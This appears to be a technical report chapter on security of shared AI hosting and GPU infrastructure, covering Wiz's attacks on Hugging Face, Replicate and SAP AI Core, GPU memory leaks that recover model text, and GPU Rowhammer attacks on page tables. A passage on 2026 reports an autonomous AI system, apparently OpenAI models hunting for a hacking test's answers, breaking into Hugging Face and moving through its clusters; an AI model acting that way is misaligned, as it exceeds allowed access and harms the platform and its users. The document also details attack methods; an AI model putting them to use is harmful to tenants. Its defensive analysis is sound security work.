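Some platforms run models that their customers upload. In 2024 Wiz tested three such platforms by posing as an ordinary customer, and on each it reached systems or data it should not have had access to.

The first was Hugging Face, the largest public collection of AI models, which also lets visitors try models on its machines. At the time, many models came as pickle files. Wiz took a copy of the language model GPT-2, added a command that opened a remote connection, and uploaded it as a private model. When Wiz sent the model a request, the platform loaded the file and ran the command. Hugging Face scanned for dangerous pickle files and labeled them, but still ran them.

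Wiz's code was now running in a pod on a Kubernetes cluster at Amazon. Pods there could query the Amazon service that gives each machine its credentials, so Wiz could get the credentials of the machine running its pod. It used them to get a Kubernetes token, list the other pods and read secrets that could have given access to other customers' models. In a separate service for hosting applications, Wiz could also overwrite other customers' container images in a shared store.

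Hugging Face fixed these problems and tightened the separation around the environments where models run. It also promoted Safetensors, a format that holds only the weights and a description of them, so loading a file runs no code. It decided against banning pickle because so many people still used it.

Replicate's customers upload a whole container with their own code in it, so a safe file format would not have protected the platform. According to Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models*, the customer's container shared a pod, and therefore a network connection, with a trusted container that fetched work for it. Wiz's container was also allowed to capture and forge network packets. Wiz used this to watch the trusted container's unencrypted traffic to a central queue, which held requests from many customers.

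The queue required a password that Wiz didn't have, so Wiz injected its own commands into a connection that the trusted container had already opened and authenticated. The commands took a request out of the queue, changed the address for status updates to a server that Wiz controlled, and put the request back. Wiz's server then received the prompt and the answer, and could alter the answer. Wiz did this only to a request from its own second account.

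*Shared network vulnerability disclosure* (nickstenning, philandstuff and zeke, 2024), Replicate's account of the incident, says the company had known that this traffic needed encryption but had put off the work because it believed the containers had separate networks. Within 24 hours of speaking with Wiz, Replicate removed the packet-handling rights from all model containers, and by 20 February 2024 it was encrypting the traffic. It found no evidence that anyone else had used the flaw.

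The third platform, SAP AI Core, runs customers' training jobs, so Wiz needed no flaw to run code on it. A proxy limited what the job could reach on the network. In *SAPwned*, Wiz describes getting around the proxy by running the job under user ID 1337, the proxy's own ID, which the traffic rules exempted. Inside the network, Wiz found an installation service that accepted commands without a login and used it to start a pod with administrator rights over the whole cluster. Wiz could then read other customers' models, data, and passwords for outside cloud accounts.

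SAP's first fix, in February 2024, did not hold. Wiz bypassed it within two weeks, and SAP needed until May to close everything.

Wiz did not break out of its container through the kernel on either Replicate or SAP AI Core. At Replicate, the separation of networks and passwords failed. Even Kata Containers, which give each pod its own virtual machine, would not have kept Wiz away from the trusted container there, because Wiz's container was in the same pod.

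### Hosting platforms in 2026

In July 2026 an autonomous AI system broke into Hugging Face. The attack began much like Wiz's test, but with a dataset instead of a model. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the dataset exploited two features that could run code on the machines that process uploads. The AI system took over a machine, collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with public models. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI later disclosed that its own models were involved in the attack.

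Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt (2026), in *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*, say the models were looking for the answers to a hacking test. They add that the cluster lacked a standard precaution, a rule against starting privileged pods. The improvements Hugging Face described in 2024 concerned the places where models run, but this attack came through the workers that prepare data. Any component that opens customers' files needs the same isolation as the places where models run.

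From April to July 2026, Nanos and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, a research firm that rates GPU rental companies, tested 32 clusters from 25 providers, mostly with vulnerabilities that were already public. On several providers' machines, they used the NVIDIAScape vulnerability to escape from a container, a year after NVIDIA had fixed it. They were still confined to a virtual machine, which they did not try to break out of.

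At one provider, tenants shared the Kubernetes control software, which the Kubernetes developers advise against. The installed software was more than two years old, and the network did not block traffic between tenants by default. The testers found three possible ways to run code in another tenant's environment. They built one in an afternoon and demonstrated it on their own second account.

Another tenant on that cluster was a well-known company that sells access to open models. Its customers probably didn't know whose machines handled their prompts, and according to the testers, any tenant there could have read those prompts. An attacker could also have changed the model's replies, which is especially dangerous for people who use AI agents, because an agent may carry out a command in a reply.

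Networks between GPU servers had similar faults. These networks often use InfiniBand, a fast type of connection on which partition keys determine which machines can communicate. One provider had given its tenants their own partition but left the default one active, and the testers could list 532 machines and connection points, including some that belonged to other customers.

The providers fixed the problems, and Nanos and colleagues checked many of the fixes themselves. They don't name the worst offenders or say how many of the 25 let one tenant reach another's data, so their results show that such failures still happen but not how common they are.

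### Exposed monitoring services

Operators also monitor their GPUs with programs such as NVIDIA's DCGM Exporter, which publishes each GPU's model, identification number, temperature, memory use, power consumption and errors over unencrypted HTTP. The security firm Lava scanned the internet for it four times between March and May 2026. According to Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring*, Lava found more than 2,000 servers that accepted requests from anyone. They listed more than 12,000 GPUs, worth an estimated $100 million, at nearly 300 organisations.

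None of this data contains prompts, answers or weights. An outsider could see, for example, that a server had eight busy H100s, but not what they were running. The scans therefore don't show that outsiders could read the models on 12,000 GPUs.

The readings help an attacker choose a target. Lava found another 12,096 servers on which Node Exporter, a general monitoring program, exposed details of high-speed network cards. Some also revealed the exact versions of their operating system and firmware, which an attacker can look up in a list of known vulnerabilities.

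About a quarter of the servers with DCGM Exporter also had a more direct problem, CVE-2026-47483, which exposes a debugging function that holds a request open for as long as the caller specifies. Enough simultaneous requests use up the exporter's memory and crash it, and the load can slow down the model on the same machine. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-47483* (2026) rates the severity at 8.2, almost entirely for disruption. It rates the loss of confidentiality as low and lists no known exploitation.

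Lava first blamed careless operators but then found the debugging function open in NVIDIA's unmodified container. Version 4.8.2 fixes the flaw, and the function is now off by default. AMD's own exporter had a similar flaw. By default, it accepted connections from any network without a login.

A provider's internal monitoring can reveal more. Nanos and colleagues received a dashboard that was meant to show only their own machines, but its key gave access to every tenant's measurements. These included project names, request counts from vLLM servers and the activity of banks and a national intelligence agency. These are still not prompts, but a list of a customer's projects may itself be confidential.

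### Separating tenants and components

The most thorough defence is to give each tenant a separate server on separate machines. A flaw in vLLM then exposes only the tenant whose server the attacker got into. This is expensive for small customers because each server needs its own copy of the weights and can batch only its own tenant's requests. Ten tenants with the 70-billion-parameter model need at least twenty H100s. A hospital with hundreds of users might fill a batch, but a single doctor would pay for GPUs running at a small fraction of their capacity.

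Separate machines also need to be thoroughly wiped between customers. Many GPU servers have a network card that runs its own operating system, and reinstalling the server doesn't change what is on the card. Nanos and colleagues found at least one machine on which a customer could have reached the card and, with the usual administrator rights, installed software that would still be there for the next customer.

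Other defences cost much less. Operators can refuse pickle files, require a login between internal services, encrypt their traffic and block connections that a component doesn't need. Wiz's attack on Replicate relied on both the packet-handling rights and the unencrypted queue, so fixing either would have stopped it. At SAP, requiring a login for the installation service would have prevented a network bypass from leading to control of the cluster. However, none of these measures separates users inside a shared server.

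### Tracking each user's data inside the GPU

Shi and colleagues designed GIFT to isolate users from one another even when an attacker controls the inference server. Because the server program mostly moves data without needing to read it, it can work with encrypted data. A much smaller program, the monitor, holds the keys and has sole control of the GPU. The monitor has 5,600 lines of code and runs in its own virtual machine.

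A request passes through GIFT as follows:

1. The user's device splits the prompt into tokens and encrypts each one with that user's key. It adds a random number to every token, so that repeated words don't produce repeated ciphertext.
2. The server schedules the encrypted request as usual and asks the monitor to start a GPU program.
3. The monitor decrypts the tokens, copies them to the GPU and records which user owns each region of GPU memory.
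4. Before it starts any GPU program, the monitor checks whether the program would combine two users' data. If so, it refuses.
5. The monitor encrypts each result with its owner's key and returns it to the server.

In the Alice and Bob attack, the monitor would detect a request to use Alice's cache blocks to compute Bob's answer and would not start the program. It also does not allow programs to read memory that has no recorded owner, including memory that holds data left over from earlier requests.

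Earlier systems that tracked data on GPUs followed every instruction, which made programs 2.5 to 5.7 times slower. GPU programs for language models are predictable, so GIFT instead uses a rule, written in advance, for how data flows through each type of program. One user's data also tends to be stored together in memory, so one ownership record can cover a whole row of numbers.

The paper's example is a program that adds a fixed list of numbers to each row of a table with B rows and H columns. Tracking every instruction takes 7 × B × H operations, while GIFT's rule takes 2 × B + 1. For 50 rows of 8,192 numbers, that is 101 operations instead of about 2.9 million. The monitor does this work on the CPU while the GPU runs earlier programs.

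On a server with eight NVIDIA A800 GPUs, GIFT reduced the number of requests handled by at most 4.1% with vLLM and 2.3% with DistServe, another inference server. It used up to 1.24 extra processor cores and less than 130 MB of memory. A second version, GIFT-CC, puts the monitor and GPU inside a trusted execution environment to keep the operator out too. On a single H100, the reduction was up to 6.7%, or 10.7% with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to check. Most of the 10.7% reduction came from NVIDIA's encryption between processor and GPU, since GIFT-CC was 2.1% slower than an ordinary server inside the same protected environment.

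This overhead is small compared with that of a separate server for each tenant, but GIFT covers less. It does not address tampering that makes answers wrong, or side channels such as timing leaks from cached prompts. Shi and colleagues designed it to protect user data and did not test it against theft of weights. People also have to write the rules partly by hand, and the existing library covers 29 families of GPU programs.

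The harder limitation is that GIFT works only if the server never needs to read or change what users send. A provider that screens prompts for abuse has to read them, and a server that accepts video has to decode it. That work would have to move to the user's device or into the monitor. Moving vLLM's video decoder into the monitor would have put the flaw behind CVE-2026-22778 in the one program that holds every user's key.

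## Data left behind in GPU memory

A GPU program's data stays in the chip's memory after the program ends, and the next tenant can read it if nobody erases it first. Researchers have recovered language-model text this way on GPUs from AMD and NVIDIA.

### Where a GPU keeps its data

A GPU is made up of many compute units, small processors that work in parallel. The AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, a large desktop card, has 84. Programs on a GPU use four kinds of memory:

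- Global memory is the GPU's main memory, which holds the weights and the KV cache. Every compute unit can use it.
- Caches hold copies of recently used parts of global memory. The hardware decides what goes into them.
- Local memory is a small, fast scratch area inside each compute unit, typically 16 to 64 KB. The GPU program decides what to put there, usually numbers it will need many times. NVIDIA calls it shared memory.
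- Registers hold the numbers that a compute unit is calculating with at that moment. If a program needs more registers than the chip has, the compiler moves the excess to global memory, which is called spilling.

Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024) explain in *LeftoverLocals* that a GPU generally runs one program to completion before starting the next. A language model runs as a long series of short programs, roughly one or more per layer, so another user's program can run between two layers, using the same local memory and registers.

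Erasing leftover data takes time, and a correctly written program doesn't need it erased, because the program writes to memory before reading from it. Operating systems erase main memory anyway, for security. *Vulnerable GPU Memory Management* (2016) points out that a process on the CPU always reads zeros from memory it has not yet written to, and that GPUs gave no such guarantee.

Researchers first demonstrated the consequences on NVIDIA hardware. *CUDA Leaks* (Di Pietro, Lombardi and Villani, 2013) tested a Tesla C2050, built for data centres, and a GeForce GT 640, built for home computers. On both cards, one process could read everything another had left in local memory until that other process exited, when NVIDIA's software erased it. Global memory leaked after a process exited, because a new process that requested the same amount of memory received the old one's data. In a trial against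 encryption software, this second leak exposed the secret text or part of the key in 30% of attempts on the GeForce and 12% on the Tesla.

### The LeftoverLocals test

A decade later, Tyler Sorensen of the security firm Trail of Bits checked whether other makers' GPUs had the same fault in local memory. The firm's *LeftoverLocals* (2024) describes a test with two programs. One, the writer, fills local memory with a recognisable value, such as 123. The other, the listener, reserves all the local memory it can get, writes nothing to it, and copies whatever is there to global memory, where the listener's owner can inspect it. Both programs run repeatedly, as different users or in different containers. If the listener's copy contains 123, the GPU is vulnerable.

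The listener can be written in fewer than ten lines of code and runs without special privileges. Nothing records that it has read leftover data, so a victim has almost no way to notice.

Trail of Bits tested 11 devices from seven makers and found the fault on GPUs from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm. Google later observed it on some Imagination Technologies GPUs, though the Imagination device that Trail of Bits tested had returned only zeros. NVIDIA and Intel devices also returned only zeros, and NVIDIA confirmed that its products were not affected. Trail of Bits suggests that the earlier research on NVIDIA's cards may explain this. Arm's GPUs returned some non-zero data but never the value the test had written, and Arm concluded that this was not a leak.

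CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability reporting, published the flaw as CVE-2023-4969 on 16 January 2024. The GPU makers had about four months to prepare before then.

### From leftover numbers to the model's answer

Trail of Bits attacked a chat session on the Radeon RX 7900 XT to show how the flaw affected language models. The victim ran WizardLM-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, in llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on one's own computer. The card's 84 compute units each have 64 KB of local memory, so the listener could collect about 5.5 MB every time it ran.

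The attacker first has to find out which model the victim is using. A GPU multiplies large matrices in pieces, or tiles. It copies a tile of weights and a tile of inputs into local memory, multiplies them and repeats with the next pair. When the program for a layer ends, the last tiles remain in local memory, and about half of that data is weights and half is inputs. The model has roughly 33 layers, so the leak adds up to about 181 MB per query, including around 80 MB of weights.

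That is enough to recognise a model that anyone can download, but far too little to copy one, since 7 billion weights take up more than 4 GB even at 5 bits each. The attack therefore threatens users' conversations much more than secret weights. Sorensen and Khlaaf note that it requires the victim to use a model that the attacker can obtain.

Once the attacker has a copy of the model, only the last layer matters. It multiplies the final hidden state by a matrix of weights to get a score for every possible token. The matrix takes up about 128 MB, but the hidden state takes up only about 4 KB and fits into local memory whole. The attacker proceeds as follows:

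1. Run the listener repeatedly while the victim's model is generating an answer.
2. Search each copy of local memory for 4 KB of numbers with zeros on either side. In the tests, this pattern almost always came from the last layer.
3. Multiply those numbers by the matrix from the downloaded model, which gives the token that the victim's model has just produced.
4. Repeat for the next token.

The recovered text contained several kinds of errors. A word appeared twice if the listener ran twice before the model had computed its next token, and a word was missing if the listener did not run immediately after the last layer. Sometimes the listener misidentified other data as the last layer and produced a junk word. When it captured a slightly damaged copy of the hidden state, it produced a word with a similar meaning, such as "Facebook" in place of another company's name.

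Trail of Bits published an example in which the answer is easy to follow despite these errors, but gave no error rate. The researchers also made the victim's software easier to attack. Their version of llama.cpp did not keep the whole hidden state in local memory, so they replaced that part of the program with their own version, which followed standard advice for fast GPU code. They believed they could attack the original with more complicated algebra, but did not carry out that attack.

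### Leftovers in registers and global memory

NVIDIA's good result applied to local memory, but in the same month *Whispering Pixels* (Pustelnik, Sass and Seifert, 2024) reported leftover data in the registers of GPUs from Apple, Qualcomm and NVIDIA. The Apple and Qualcomm chips left all register contents behind. On the NVIDIA card, a consumer RTX 2070, the researchers could recover only numbers that the earlier program had also written to memory, and only about half of those.

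Even that was enough to read text from GPT-2, an early open language model. GPT-2 turns each token into a list of 768 numbers that depends only on the token and its position in the text. With 50,257 tokens and 1,024 positions, there are about 51 million possible lists. The attacker calculates these lists in advance and searches them for the stolen numbers, 16 at a time. In the experiments, this identified every token correctly, at 22.5 seconds per token. The attack can reveal both the prompt and the answer, because the model processes each token it generates before producing the next.

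This attack takes more skill than LeftoverLocals. Ordinary compilers don't produce code that reads a register before writing to it, so the attacker has to edit the GPU program's machine code by hand. All three makers reproduced the fault and told the researchers they were working on fixes.

AMD's *CROSS-PROCESS GPU MEMORY DISCLOSURE*, first published in February 2025, describes a flaw in the company's Linux drivers that let one process read data another had left in global memory. Version 6.10 of the Linux kernel fixed it. The flaw affected Radeon cards and processors with built-in graphics, but not AMD's Instinct accelerators for data centres, from the MI100 to the MI300X.

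### What the makers repaired

Apple told Trail of Bits that its A17 and M3 chips contained fixes for LeftoverLocals. An older iPad also passed a retest in January 2024, but a MacBook Air with an M2 chip still leaked data, and Apple gave no details about other devices. Qualcomm released new firmware that month. According to SC Media, it covered the Adreno 630 family of GPUs, while devices with the older Adreno 540 might still be vulnerable and further patches were in progress. Imagination fixed the flaw in driver version 23.3, which it gave to its customers in December 2023, and owners of the affected phones and tablets depend on those customers to pass it on.

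AMD took the longest to release a fix. Its *GPU Memory Leaks* describes a new operating mode, which an administrator must switch on, that clears the GPU between processes and prevents them from running at the same time. Phoronix's *AMD Implementing Process Isolation Support For Their GPU/Accelerator Driver* reports that the Linux version was written for Instinct accelerators first. Drivers with the new mode began to appear in May 2024, but the Instinct MI210 did not get the firmware that protects virtual machines from each other until June 2025.

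The same mode also clears registers. AMD's *Uninitialized GPU Register Access*, last revised in February 2026, still listed only target dates for the Windows drivers of several older desktop cards, including the Radeon RX 5000 and 6000 series, and those dates had passed two to four months before the revision. An AMD machine may therefore still leak data because no driver is available or because nobody has turned the protection on.

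### Who can clear the memory, and at what cost

A programmer can add instructions that overwrite local memory with zeros at the end of each GPU program, but the compiler may remove them. Compilers try to remove work that has no effect on a program's result, such as writing zeros that the program never reads. Programmers can mark the memory as "volatile", which tells the compiler to keep every access. Di Pietro and colleagues avoided the problem by overwriting the memory with a number from their input data instead of zero.

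Checking whether the clearing code has survived is hard because systems seldom store the finished GPU program and few tools can analyse it. Most of the code that runs a language model also comes from libraries the operator didn't write. On NVIDIA's cards, Pustelnik and colleagues found that a program could not protect its registers with clearing code.

The driver can clear leftover data after each program, but this protects the data only if no other program runs first. Mesa, an open-source collection of graphics drivers, already cleared local memory on AMD GPUs before LeftoverLocals, but it used a separate GPU program, so a listener could run between the victim's program and the clearing. AMD's new mode closes this gap. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *AMDGPU Process Isolation*, the driver lets only one process use the GPU at a time and clears local memory and registers before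 the next one starts. An administrator can also trigger the clearing manually, for instance when a user logs out.

Pustelnik and colleagues consider firmware the simplest place to fix the register leak, since it could clear registers whenever it assigns them to a new program. Only the manufacturer can make this change, because GPUs run only firmware that the manufacturer has signed. The researchers also propose that the operating system inspect each GPU program and refuse any that reads a register before writing to it, but someone would first have to write a fast, compact tool to do this.

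Clearing the small memories adds little delay if it happens rarely. Di Pietro and colleagues measured an extra 0.27 milliseconds on the Tesla and 1.66 on the GeForce, regardless of how much local memory they cleared. A user wouldn't notice this once per session. But if a 33-layer model on the Tesla cleared its local memory after every layer, it would add about 9 milliseconds per token. Clearing only when the GPU switches to another process avoids most of that delay.

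The time needed to overwrite global memory grows with the amount being overwritten. An H100 would need about 24 milliseconds to overwrite all 80 GB, assuming it writes as fast as it reads. That delay is negligible when one tenant replaces another.

AMD expects the clearing to reduce performance less than the ban on running processes side by side. It says the loss depends on how many processes would otherwise have shared the GPU, but gives no figures. An inference server with a GPU to itself should slow down very little. The mode reduces performance most on machines where many users share a GPU, which are also the machines that need it.

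### What clearing cannot protect

To exploit LeftoverLocals, an attacker must be able to run their own code on the victim's GPU while the victim is using it. A customer who only sends prompts to a hosted model can't do that. Trail of Bits considered many cloud services safe because they rent out whole GPUs or divide them in hardware, but it had too little information about their systems to be sure. It observed the leak on Linux servers with several users, and Docker containers didn't stop it.

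On phones, the malicious app had to run beside the victim's app or come to the foreground immediately after it. Websites could not carry out the attack, because browsers clear the memory before a page's GPU program can read it. People who shared a server or ran a model on their own laptop alongside untrusted software were therefore the most exposed, even though many people run models locally for privacy.

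Clearing also protects only memory that its owner has released, because the driver cannot erase weights and caches that a service is still using. Di Pietro and colleagues showed on the GeForce that such memory can leak. Their program requested thousands more registers than the chip had, and the excess spilled into global memory that another process was still using. The program could read parts of that memory but not change it. To prevent this, the driver must assign memory correctly, but an attacker who corrupts the GPU's page tables can bypass even a correct assignment.

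Clearing memory between processes also does not separate the users of one inference server. When a conversation ends, the server keeps the cache blocks and assigns them to another user's request. The same process owns that memory throughout, so the driver does not clear it between users.

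## Memory corruption that defeats GPU page tables

Page tables have to protect the weights and conversations that a running model is using. In 2026, three research teams showed that an unprivileged program can corrupt those tables on some NVIDIA cards by exploiting a physical weakness in the memory chips.

### How a GPU translates an address

Each GPU process has its own page tables, arranged in four or five levels. The GPU uses part of a virtual address to find an entry in the first table, which points to a table at the next level, and so on. The last entry contains the number of a page frame, a fixed piece of physical memory.

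An entry for a 2 MB page takes up 16 bytes. It contains the frame number and a few flags, including one that makes the page read-only and one that indicates whether the frame is in the GPU's own memory or the host's.

GPU page tables are stored in GPU memory because the chip needs them constantly, and fetching them from the host would be much slower. The driver writes the tables and doesn't give any program an address that maps to them, so a program can't edit its own tables through ordinary reads and writes. But the tables are stored in the same kind of memory cells as everything else on the card, and an attacker can sometimes change a cell without access to it.

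### How Rowhammer flips a bit

A memory chip stores each bit as an electric charge in a tiny cell, and the cells form rows. To read part of a row, the chip activates the whole row, which drains a little charge from the rows next to it. Normally this does no harm, because the chip refreshes every row at least once every 32 milliseconds. In a Rowhammer attack, a program activates one row so many times between refreshes that a cell in a neighbouring row loses its charge and its bit changes. Page tables can't prevent this, because the program reads only memory that belongs to it.

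Researchers have known about the Rowhammer effect in ordinary computer memory for more than a decade, and manufacturers have added a defence called Target Row Refresh. The chip keeps a short list of frequently activated rows and refreshes their neighbours early. Attackers get around it by also reading many decoy rows, until the row they are using for the attack drops off the list. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first study to show bit flips in GDDR6, the memory on many graphics and workstation cards.

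GPUs are hard to attack in this way. Hu, Brown and colleagues, in *GDDRHammer*, report that one GPU memory access takes around 300 nanoseconds, about five times as long as on an ordinary processor, so the attacker has to run many threads at once. Most of those accesses must go to decoys. The first attacks activated the important row only once per refresh interval of 1.9 microseconds, or about 17,000 times in 32 milliseconds. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, found that the most sensitive cells on four NVIDIA cards needed between 12,300 and 15,800 activations to flip. The early attacks therefore barely reached the threshold and found very few flips.

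### From damaged weights to control of the tables

GPUHammer produced eight bit flips across four banks (separate sections of a memory chip) of an RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB. These were enough to corrupt the weights of another user's model and make it less accurate. Computers store fractions using an exponent, so a single flip can change a weight greatly. If the highest exponent bit flips in a 16-bit weight of 0.01, the weight becomes about 655. However, the attacker could only corrupt data, and only if it happened to lie on a weak cell.

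In GPUBreach, Lin and colleagues instead flipped a bit in one of the attacker's own page-table entries. If the entry points to frame 4,096 and the bit worth 8 flips, the entry then points to frame 4,104, eight pages (16 MB) further on. If that frame happens to hold another of the attacker's page tables, the attacker's program can now read and write that table like ordinary data. The program can enter any frame number in the table, and the GPU will then let it read or write that frame. By changing the number repeatedly, the program can reach all of GPU memory, including other tenants' weights, prompts and caches.

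For this to work, a page table has to lie on a weak cell, next to rows that the attacker can hammer. NVIDIA's driver normally keeps the two apart. It puts page tables into a 2 MB region of their own, 64 to 128 MB away from the program's data. Only when that region is full does the driver open another, and it takes the new region from the same pool as program data. The attacker therefore has to fill the first region, which at first sight is impossible:

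2 MB ÷ 16 bytes = 131,072 entries

131,072 entries × 2 MB = 256 GB

That is more than five times the memory of an A6000, and more than the 180 GB of NVIDIA's B200, a recent data-centre chip. The driver also supports smaller pages, which need far less data per entry, but it chooses the page size itself and merges small pages into large ones where it can. Lin and colleagues found a pattern of requests that made it use 4 KB pages, whose entries take up 8 bytes each:

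2 MB ÷ 8 bytes = 262,144 entries

262,144 entries × 4 KB = 1 GB

The driver doesn't notify a program when it opens a new region, so the researchers inferred this from timing. They kept GPU memory almost full, so that opening a region forced the driver to move other data to the host and made the next access noticeably slower. They could steer the new region onto a weak cell by choosing which piece of memory to free just before the driver opened it.

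Hammering six banks of an A6000 produced 34 bit flips, nine of them in a suitable position within a page-table entry. The search took about three hours per usable flip, and the attack then took 17 seconds on average.

### What the attack reached

Lin and colleagues first stole cryptographic keys from another process. NVIDIA's cuPQC library keeps a secret key in GPU memory for only about 0.6 milliseconds while setting up an encrypted connection, but copying all of GPU memory takes more than ten seconds. The researchers therefore identified in advance roughly 100 pages that might hold the key and read only those. They recovered the complete key in 44 of 1,000 attempts.

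Model weights are much easier to steal because they don't move. The researchers copied the weights of several language models with about 7 billion parameters from a running inference server, which took about a minute and a half. They calculated simple statistics for each layer, such as the average weight and the share of zeros, and compared them with those of four public models. The comparison correctly identified which of the four each victim's model was based on. The paper doesn't report rebuilding a working model from the copy.

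In the third experiment, Lin and colleagues tampered with program code, which is also stored in GPU memory. They changed a single instruction in cuBLAS, NVIDIA's matrix multiplication library, and the accuracy of five image classifiers fell from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1%, roughly the rate of random guessing among the benchmark's 1,000 categories. Running time changed by less than 7%. An operator who checked the weights would have found them intact, and users have no ordinary way to inspect the code on the GPU.

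A subtler change would be worse for a hospital's summarising service than one that turns every answer into nonsense. The paper reports no attempt at this, but an attacker who can write to any part of GPU memory could also alter weights or cached conversations.

### Why the IOMMU did not protect the host

An attacker can also point the GPU at host memory by changing the flag that indicates where a frame lies. If the IOMMU is off, the GPU can then read and write all of that memory. In GPUBreach, the IOMMU was on and confined the GPU to a few buffers that the driver had set aside for it.

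Access to those buffers was enough for an attack. The driver and the GPU use them to exchange messages and error reports, so the IOMMU has to let the GPU write to them. Normally only trusted parts of the GPU do so, and the driver relied on the buffers' contents. Lin and colleagues counted dozens of places where the driver used a value from a buffer without checking it.

Each message to the exploited driver states how many pieces it has, and the driver copies them into an area with room for 16. A false count of 17 made the driver write past the end, overwriting pointers that it used a moment later. The attacker could then change four bytes at a time anywhere in the kernel's memory, and used this to give an ordinary process root privileges. The IOMMU did not stop the attack because the GPU wrote only to permitted addresses, and it was the driver that corrupted the kernel's memory.

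The attacker also needs to know where certain data lies in the kernel, which the researchers assumed an attacker could learn through other side channels. The GPU needs a reset afterwards, but the host keeps running. Every driver version the team tested, from 545.23.08 to 580.95.05, had the flaws. With simulated bit flips, the same method worked on a laptop RTX 3080 and on an L4, a server card.

### GDDRHammer and GeForge

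The Hacker News (2026) reported in April on GPUBreach and two other attacks. The teams presented all three in the same session of a security conference.

The best evidence on how common the problem is comes from Hu and colleagues, who caused bit flips on 16 of the 17 RTX A6000 cards they tested. They caused none on the eight cards they tested from Ada, the NVIDIA generation that followed. They hammered the rows on both sides of the target, timed their accesses for the part of each refresh interval that the chip's defence does not cover, and worked on six banks at once. This produced an average of 129 flips per bank, though the most affected card had 17 times as many as the least affected.

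They also filled the page-table region differently, by mapping a huge number of virtual addresses to the same piece of memory, which creates many entries but uses little data. Once they had a list of usable flips, they needed 63 seconds on average to reach any part of the host's memory.

In *GeForge*, Wan, Guo and colleagues attacked one level higher, in the directory that points to the page tables, where a bit flip made the GPU accept a forged table. They also showed that the problem extends to home computers by causing flips on a GeForce RTX 3060, a common gaming card. Tom's Hardware reports 1,171 flips on that card.

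Both attacks reach host memory only if the IOMMU is off, which is the default in BIOS settings according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026). The table uses the flip counts that the GPUThor paper collected for the RTX A6000. GDDRHammer's figure comes from a single card, and its average over 16 cards was higher, at 1,032.

| Attack | Flips per GB | What the attacker gained | IOMMU |
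|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Damage to another user's weights | Not involved |
| GeForge | 18 | All GPU and host memory | Off |
| GPUBreach | 45 | All GPU memory, root on the host | On |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | All GPU and host memory | Off |

### Error correction

All four attacks assumed that error correction was off. In a July 2025 security notice, NVIDIA recommended turning it on, and it gave Hu and colleagues the same advice.

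With error correction, the GPU stores 2 extra bytes for every 32 bytes of data. These let it repair one flipped bit in each 16-byte block and detect two. The extra bytes take up 6.25% of memory, or 3 GB on an A6000, and programs run up to 10% slower. Many operators prefer not to use error correction. GDDR6 cards come with it off, and Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers that rented out such cards with it off.

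Error correction stopped the early attacks because their bit flips rarely fell in the same block. If 758 flips fall at random in each GB, which has 67 million blocks, two will share a block about once in every 230 GB. The defence depends on flips being rare, and in September 2026 the GPUThor paper showed that they are not always rare.

Lin and colleagues built GPUThor to activate the important row much more often than the decoys. Earlier attempts had failed, probably because the GPU merges repeated requests for the same row into one activation. The researchers found a way to keep the requests separate. They also discovered that the chip's defence acts only about once every 72 refresh intervals, while earlier work had assumed it acts in every interval. They could therefore activate a row up to 110,000 times in 32 milliseconds, 6.6 times as often as GPUHammer.

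Four cards from NVIDIA's Ampere generation had between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per GB. With error correction off, a complete attack on the A6000 took 1.1 minutes, compared with almost 22 hours using GPUHammer's method. The worst card, an RTX A5000, had 306 blocks with two flips and two blocks with three. Random placement would give about 265 blocks with two flips, so the number of flips is enough to explain them.

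The researchers then turned on error correction on their A6000 and attacked it in two ways.

- Two flips in one block: the GPU detects the error, stops every program and needs a reset. But it takes about 10 milliseconds to stop, and until then it uses the corrupted entry. Of 94 such errors, 26 were in a useful position. Taking over the host took less than a millisecond, but only with the IOMMU off.
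- Three flips in one block: the GPU mistakes the pattern for a single flip, changes a fourth bit and carries on as if it had repaired the error. The team found one such case, and it led to root on the host with the IOMMU on.

Finding suitable bit flips without crashing the GPU took about four days, and the final attack took less than two minutes. Causing disruption alone is easier. The A6000 had about one uncorrectable error per hour, and a cloud server takes about 20 minutes to recover from each, for a total of about 5.5 hours of downtime a day.

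These results come from one card, and the most serious result depends on a single triple flip. The team couldn't repeat the test on the more vulnerable A5000 because it had rented that card from a provider that doesn't let customers turn error correction on. Even so, one working case shows that error correction doesn't make a GDDR6 card safe to share.

Error-correcting code (ECC) is still worth its overhead on a card that runs other people's code. It extended the attack's preparation from about a minute to four days, and an administrator who watches the GPU's count of corrected errors could notice the attack in that time. However, the count largely stops rising after a few thousand errors.

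Lin and colleagues reported GPUBreach to NVIDIA in November 2025, and NVIDIA replied that it might update its notice. They reported GPUThor on 29 April 2026. NVIDIA asked them to keep it confidential until 25 August, when it planned to publish a new notice.

### Which GPUs and tenants are at risk

The largest language models mostly run on data-centre GPUs with HBM, a different type of memory that sits in stacks next to the processor. When Lin and colleagues wrote the GPUBreach paper, nobody had demonstrated a Rowhammer attack on such a GPU. The GPUThor team later tried their attack on an A30, which has HBM2, and found no flips. They also found none on the A10, L4 and L40, which are data-centre cards without HBM, or on several newer desktop and workstation cards. The doctor's letter, on four H100s, is therefore outside the range of any attack described here.

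These results are only limited evidence that the cards are safe, because the team tested just 1 GB of memory on each model, with patterns designed for other chips. HBM2 memory is not immune, since *GPUHammer* cites laboratory tests in which bits in HBM2 chips on a special test board flipped after around 20,000 activations. NVIDIA has also warned that several generations may be affected, including Hopper (the H100's generation) and its successor, Blackwell. GPUThor shows how quickly such results can become outdated, as the count on the same model of card rose from 16 flips per GB to more than 114,000 in little over a year.

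The newest memory types, HBM3 and GDDR7, have error correction inside each chip. Data-centre GPUs since the A100 can also confine an uncorrectable error to the program that encountered it, which makes it harder to crash other tenants' work. Lin and colleagues expect triple flips to get past these measures too, but haven't shown it.

As with LeftoverLocals, an attacker must be able to run their own GPU programs on the card. Tenants who share a GDDR6 card with strangers are the most exposed, whether they take turns on it or use it at the same time. On a single-user workstation, someone who breaks into an ordinary account can use the attack to become root.

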